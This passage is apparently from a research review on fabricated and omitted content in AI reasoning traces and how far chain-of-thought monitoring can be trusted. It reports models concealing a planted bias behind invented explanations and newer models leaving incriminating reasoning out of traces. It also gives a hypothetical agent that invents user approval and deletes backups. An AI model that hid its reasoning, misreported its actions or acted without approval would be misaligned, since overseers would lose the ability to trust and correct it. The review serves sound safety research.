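The insertions reduced how often the item appeared by 56 to 93 percentage points. This is strong evidence that text in a trace can change an answer, but weaker evidence that invented facts can, because the inserted text also contained a decision, "NO Einstein". The model may have followed the decision and ignored the reason given for it. Inserting each one alone would separate their effects. An invented job title in the middle of a trace contains no such decision, so there is no reason to expect an effect this large from it.

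On average across the three models, 92% of replies did not acknowledge the extreme reason and 60% did not acknowledge the plausible one. Many gave another explanation, for example that the list favoured a variety of fields. Such explanations are fabricated details about the model's earlier reasoning, and an annotator can check them against the earlier trace.

The judge was fairly reliable. Three annotators labelled 500 replies, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.87, and the judge matched their majority label on 93.6%. It is less clear which responses the acknowledgement rates cover. Hao and colleagues say the follow-up question was for responses that had dropped the item, but they also report asking it after all 30,000 insertions. If they did ask it every time, the rates include lists in which the item was still present and the model had nothing to acknowledge. With plausible reasons, DeepSeek-R1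 dropped the item in only 56.4% of cases, so its acknowledgement rate among those cases could be as high as 63% (35.3/56.4), rather than 35.3%. With extreme reasons, the same adjustment would raise its rate only from 5.1% to 6.9%.

The researchers interpret the missing acknowledgements as concealment, and one printed trace supports this. In it, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "I can't reveal that irrational bias" before giving an academic-sounding explanation. But in both conversations that they print in full, the system prompt stated that the model's reasoning was private and that the user couldn't see it without the model's permission. Those instructions encourage a model to withhold its reasoning, so the two conversations are poor evidence of what it would do without them.

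The model's explanation also depended on where the text was inserted. In a single case with DeepSeek-R1, the researchers put the same text in the user's message, the system prompt or the trace, and the list left out Abraham Lincoln each time. When the text was in the user's message, the model openly acknowledged the omission and attributed it to the user. When it was in the trace, the model continued it as "my own decision" and later gave a different explanation.

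### False facts in rewarded traces

An invented detail that doesn't change the answer can still affect the model if the trace is used for training. Rewarding the right answer makes everything in a successful trace more likely, including its false statements. Atmakuru and Goyal tested whether models learn their own fabrications in this way.

They trained six open models on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA for trivia and QuALITY for stories and articles. The QuALITY questions gave only a title and author, and they trained the models on the texts before training them on these questions. The annotator, GPT-4.1-mini, had the full text, so it could label details that weren't in it as fabricated. Many of the false details were events that never happen in the story.

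False statements were common in right-answer traces, affecting 27% to 55% of the sentences sampled, though the rates for stories may be inflated.

For each question that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, the researchers took one successful trace and extracted a false fact from it. They turned the fact into a multiple-choice question, with the false fact and three other plausible options. They saved eight versions of the model at equal intervals during training, along with the starting version, and gave each one the question. The *memorisation score* of a false fact h is:

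m(h) = average of a(M, h) over the versions saved after h appeared − a(M, h) for the last version saved before

Here a(M, h) is 1 if version M chooses the false fact and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a false fact appears between the third and fourth saved versions. If the third version doesn't choose it and three of the five later ones do, the fact's score is 3/5 − 0, or 0.6. If the third version already chose it and four of the five later ones do, the score is 4/5 − 1, or −0.2. The published scores are averages multiplied by 100.

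| False facts from | Stories | Trivia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded traces | 5.66 | 4.01 | 4.83 |
| Questions not used in training | 0.47 | −0.13 | 0.17 |

The 4.83-point rise is modest but consistent, with a positive score for every model on both datasets. Before the relevant training step, the models already chose the false option about 74% of the time for stories and 40% for trivia, where random guessing would give 25%.

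The untrained questions control for general changes during training, such as growing confidence. They don't show that the reward was responsible, because training on a question could affect the answers to related ones in other ways. False facts from attempts with wrong answers, which training makes less likely, are a more convincing control on this point. Their average scores were about −0.2 for stories and −2.0 for trivia.

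Retracting a false statement made almost no difference to its score. On trivia questions, false facts that the trace later withdrew averaged 3.8, and those it never withdrew averaged 3.9. The difference wasn't statistically significant for any model. One author checked 200 of the labels and found that 87% of the "withdrawn" labels and 91% of the others were right. Mislabelling on that scale would shrink a true difference by only about a fifth, so a large difference would still have been visible. A study of training data therefore needs to count withdrawn fabrications, even though a study of answers might reasonably exclude them. Penalising every false statement could do harm, though, because these models solve problems partly by trying ideas and rejecting them.

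False facts from harder questions tended to have higher scores. The training method, GRPO, may explain this, because it gives each attempt credit according to how far its reward is above the average for that question:

credit = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a single right answer among eight attempts gets a credit of 2.65. When seven of the eight are right, each right answer gets 0.38. A false fact in the only successful trace therefore gets seven times as much reinforcement as a false fact in one of seven successful traces.

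Atmakuru and Goyal stress that choosing an option in a multiple-choice question isn't the same as writing the false fact unprompted. Most of the questions also had no true option. A hand check of 200 trivia questions found the true answer among the options in 39. On those 39, the models chose the true answer 27 times before training and 15 times after the first pass through the training questions, while choices of the false fact rose from 8 to 14. These numbers are small, but they show that choices of the false fact rose relative to choices of the truth, not just relative to choices of other false options.

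Two further tests support the same conclusion. After the false fact had earned a reward, the models became an average of 7.23 points less likely to choose "None of the above" when it replaced one of the options. On untrained questions, the average change was close to zero. The researchers also measured the probability that a model would generate the false fact when given the original question. It rose sharply after the relevant training step, with no comparable rise for untrained questions.

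After a second pass over the training questions, models still had most of what they had memorised. A common penalty for drifting too far from the original model lowered the average story score by only 0.52 points.

These experiments compare whole traces that earned a reward with traces that didn't, so they can't separate the effect of a false sentence from that of the text around it. A deletion test could do this by training two copies of a model on the same successful traces, but leaving the false sentences out of the update for one copy. Researchers would then compare how often each copy chooses or writes the false facts.

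## What fabricated details imply for trusting stated reasoning

A reader can't tell from a fabricated detail whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer. A trace can represent its context accurately but misrepresent the process behind the answer, or it can contain invented details and still reflect that process.

| | The trace reflects what produced the answer | The trace doesn't reflect what produced the answer |
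|---|---|---|
| Every detail is grounded | The Orchard Clinic model works from the memo's dates. Changing 1998 to 1990 in the trace changes its answer to "no" | A model diagnoses a thyroid condition from accurately copied test results. The patient's sex also swayed the diagnosis, but nothing in the trace indicates this |
| At least one detail is fabricated | The Orchard Clinic model invents a request for a one-word answer, and replies in one word because of it | A model already leaning towards "no" gives a false release date for a film, which makes "no" look right |

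The thyroid example is based on *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026). Models in that study often listed all the patient's details at the start of a trace and then ignored some of them. The patient's sex could therefore appear as a correctly copied fact with no sign that it mattered, and a check for fabrications would find nothing wrong.

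The film example is based on *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026), which tested each model on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one film came out later than another and then the reverse. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions and justified it by citing different release dates for the same film, at least one of which must be false. The share of pairs with systematically inconsistent answers, whatever the cause, ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget.

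The film example may not belong in the right-hand column. The wording of a question may change which date a model recalls, and the date may then produce the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is less likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias in the models' internal state before the reasoning began. That is evidence of an early bias, but the false date could still have added to it.

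A fabricated detail that causes an answer helps a reader understand that answer. For example, the invented request explains the one-word reply about the Orchard Clinic, and a program that removed every ungrounded sentence would remove that explanation.

One trace can also belong in more than one cell. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* describes a hypothetical case in which the prompt contains the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model claims to have seen the multiplication in a dream, works out 16, adds 7 and answers 23. The trace therefore contains both a fabricated dream and the arithmetic that produced the answer.

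### What traces leave out

Researchers have mostly studied omissions by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the trace acknowledges it. Young (2026) summarises the early work in *Lie to Me*. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as an expert's suggested answer could sway models without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

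Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rates also varied by hint and were lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint presented the answer as one the model had given earlier. Young's comparison of classifiers showed that a looser classifier can give much higher rates.

A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they recognise. A simpler explanation is that answers are much shorter than traces and leave out most of their content. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

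Newer tests are also designed to avoid counting hints that had no effect. If a hint points to the right answer, a model may switch to that answer because it solved the problem on a second attempt, and it would then have no use of the hint to acknowledge. *CRoS* (2026) uses only hints that point to wrong answers, on questions the model gets right without a hint. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

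### When the model has to write its reasoning down

A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without working anything out, so it has little need to write about it. METR tested clues that take some work to use. It gave three models maths problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

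METR examined 21,272 traces in which the model couldn't have used the clue without written reasoning. Only three plausibly failed both to show the main steps and to mention the clue. This is strong evidence that a model's reasoning will be visible when the model has to write it down. But the standard is generous, since a trace passes if it does either, and the dream trace would pass. When METR required the trace to acknowledge the clue, models often failed even with complex clues. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get models to rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them.

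Bürger and colleagues found omissions even in cases where the model needed its trace. They had Qwen3-8B choose among ten thyroid conditions, and selected cases where it had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without a trace. They then removed one sentence from the patient's record and measured how often the model was still right. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it. At least a fifth of the right answers then depended on the sentence:

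(50% − 40%) / 50% = 20%

In the experiment, this minimum averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a field headed "query on thyroxine". An LLM judge found almost no traces whose reasoning used either one. Considering a patient's sex may be medically appropriate, but a reader of the trace wouldn't know that the model had done so.

The researchers also tested whether these details affected only the final step. They took traces written without the sentence stating the detail, stopped each one where the answer had settled, and put the sentence back into the prompt. The patient's sex then had about 7% of its full effect, and the thyroxine field about 14%. Most of the influence therefore occurred while the model was writing the trace, even though the text didn't show it.

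The two studies are compatible. The models in METR's test had to decode the clue in writing. The thyroid model needed writing to reach a diagnosis, but could take the patient's sex into account without writing about it. Bürger and colleagues suggest that traces become reliable for factors that take a long series of steps to process. They haven't tested this, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters.

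Models can also do more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that recent models solve harder problems without written steps and are better at leaving out content when told to. The institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use, and it still considers monitoring useful.

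OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies some of the causes. Models that predict text better after pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it in a trace, and reinforcement learning can give them more control over what a trace contains. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through traces to get harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning.

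### Do high fabrication rates discredit traces?

One view is that if a model often invents details, nobody should treat its traces as evidence. The best support comes from cases where the invented details help justify the answer. When Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, it sometimes made up reasons for answering questions it had previously declined for lack of information. A reader convinced by those reasons would be worse off than one who had seen no trace.

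Finding one fabrication is also a good reason to doubt other claims in the same trace, because fabrications bunch together. Take again the mixture in which one trace in five has a fabrication rate of 21% and the others 1%, or 5% on average. If a reader checks one claim at random and finds it fabricated, there is an 84% chance that the trace is one of the error-prone ones:

(0.2 × 0.21) / 0.05 = 0.84

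The chance that another claim in the trace is fabricated then rises from 5% to about 18%:

0.84 × 21% + 0.16 × 1% ≈ 18%

This view also implies that traces without fabrications are trustworthy, and the thyroid traces show why they may not be. Traces can still be useful when the fabrication rate is high, because a reader can check their claims one by one, and an invented detail may be the best available explanation of what the model did. A high rate is a good reason to check any facts taken from a trace. To show that it also makes traces a poor record of the model's reasoning, researchers would have to measure fabrications and omissions in the same traces and find that the two are correlated.

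### Do fabrications matter only when they affect the answer?

If the model invents a period when Ortiz was deputy director, that doesn't harm someone who only wants to know whether Ortiz was director in 2013. Experiments partly support this view, because models usually recovered from inserted false facts on problems they could already solve.

A reader usually can't tell which details affected the answer. When a model listed the kings of Nepal, the names helped it recall the tenth king, although no step of the argument relied on them. Deleting a detail and rerunning the model can show whether the detail mattered, but few readers can do that.

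A fabricated detail can also do harm without affecting the answer. A colleague might copy the deputy post from the trace into a biography of Ortiz. An agent might save it in its notes and rely on it in a later task, and training on the trace could make the model more likely to repeat it. So the view holds for someone judging a single answer but is too narrow for anyone who reuses the trace.

### Can a trace with wrong facts reveal intentions?

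Suppose an agent writes "The user approved deleting the old backups" and then deletes them, although the user approved nothing. The false statement still helps a reviewer see why the agent may have gone ahead and which message to look for. If the trace had read "I'll delete these before anyone notices", the reviewer would have a reason to investigate even if every other sentence about the backups was wrong.

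Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring traces for this kind of intent, alongside other safety methods. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes such monitoring as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. METR's results also support this. In its tests, OpenAI's o3 read traces without seeing the prompts and judged whether the model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the cases where the model had, including nearly all of those with clues so simple that models often didn't acknowledge them.

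That success rate may not carry over to real misconduct. The clue users were working on problems they couldn't solve, so a right answer after a failed attempt could reveal that they had used the clue. The detector also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the traces that used no clue. If a detector with the same error rates monitored 10,000 runs, ten of them involving misconduct, it would catch about ten and raise about 380 false alarms.

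A more serious objection is that readers can see an intention only if the model writes it down. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for its Astra model, which reports that the model's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. A threatening sentence in a trace is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is weak reassurance, and becoming weaker as models improve.

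False facts in a trace also make the agent's intention harder to interpret. A reviewer can tell from the transcript that the agent had no approval to delete the backups, but not whether it misread a message or invented the approval as an excuse. Telling these apart takes further tests, and Yu and colleagues suggest changing the model's incentives or the information it can access.

### Discount by type of claim

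An overall fabrication rate can badly mislead a reader about a particular kind of claim. In a hypothetical study of an office agent, annotators with complete transcripts label 2,000 claims from 100 traces.

| Type of claim | Claims | Fabricated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a file contains | 1,200 | 12 | 1% |
| What a tool returned | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| General facts recalled from training | 250 | 48 | 19% |
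| "The user approved this" | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All claims | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |

A manager who knows only that 95% of all claims are grounded would give the statement "The user approved this refund" a 95% chance of being grounded, but the rate for approval claims is 60%. Approval claims probably matter most, yet they barely affect the overall rate because they make up only one claim in forty.

The difference also affects conclusions that depend on several claims. Suppose a refund is justified only if two statements about files and one about approval are all grounded. If errors are independent, the chance that all three are grounded is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.60, or about 59%. Using the overall rate for all three would give 0.95³, or about 86%. Repeating the approval in three more sentences of the trace doesn't change the chance, because the repetitions add no evidence.

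When the transcript is available, checking a claim against it is better than discounting the claim. Fabrication rates are then more useful for deciding what to check first. Fifty checks of approval claims would find about 20 fabrications, compared with two or three for fifty claims picked at random.

Rates for rare types are uncertain. With 20 fabrications in 50 claims, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%, and it would be wider if several of the claims came from the same trace. Dividing the claims further increases the uncertainty. Suppose ten of the approval claims came just before an action that the agent couldn't undo, and eight of those were fabricated. The observed rate would be 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 95%. Researchers should also choose the types before they see the results, because among many small groups a few will have high rates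 by chance. If an LLM judge labels the claims, researchers should also check its error rates for each type.

### What a reader can conclude

A reader with the sources can establish which claims in a single trace have support, which are fabricated and which remain open. An open claim shouldn't count in the model's favour. In the backup case, the reader could conclude that the agent acted without approval and that its trace contains a false account of the approval, but not that the false account caused the deletion. Even Bürger and colleagues, who sampled a thousand or more traces for each version of a prompt, make claims only about sets of traces, because their method can't show whether a detail influenced a particular response.

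Readers can use a measured rate to estimate how often a given model will fabricate a given type of detail on similar tasks. The rate can show how much checking a trace needs, and whether a new version of the model invents approvals less often than the last. It is a poor guide to other models or kinds of work, and it doesn't measure how often traces leave out what mattered.

A measured rate of zero does not rule out fabrications. If a study finds none in 300 independent claims, the true rate could be as high as 1%, since a model with that rate would produce 300 clean claims about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the judge catches only 80% of fabrications, the limit rises to about 1.2%. The limit is much higher for rare types of claim. If only ten of the 300 claims were about approval, up to 26% of such claims could be fabricated. Claims that nobody outside the developer can check, such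 as those about graders, may be false without affecting the count.

Even if a model's true rate of fabricated details were zero, its reasoning traces could still omit factors that influenced its answers. If every statement in a trace about a thyroid case were accurate, a reader would still have to remove the patient's sex from the record and run the model many more times to find out whether it had affected the answer.
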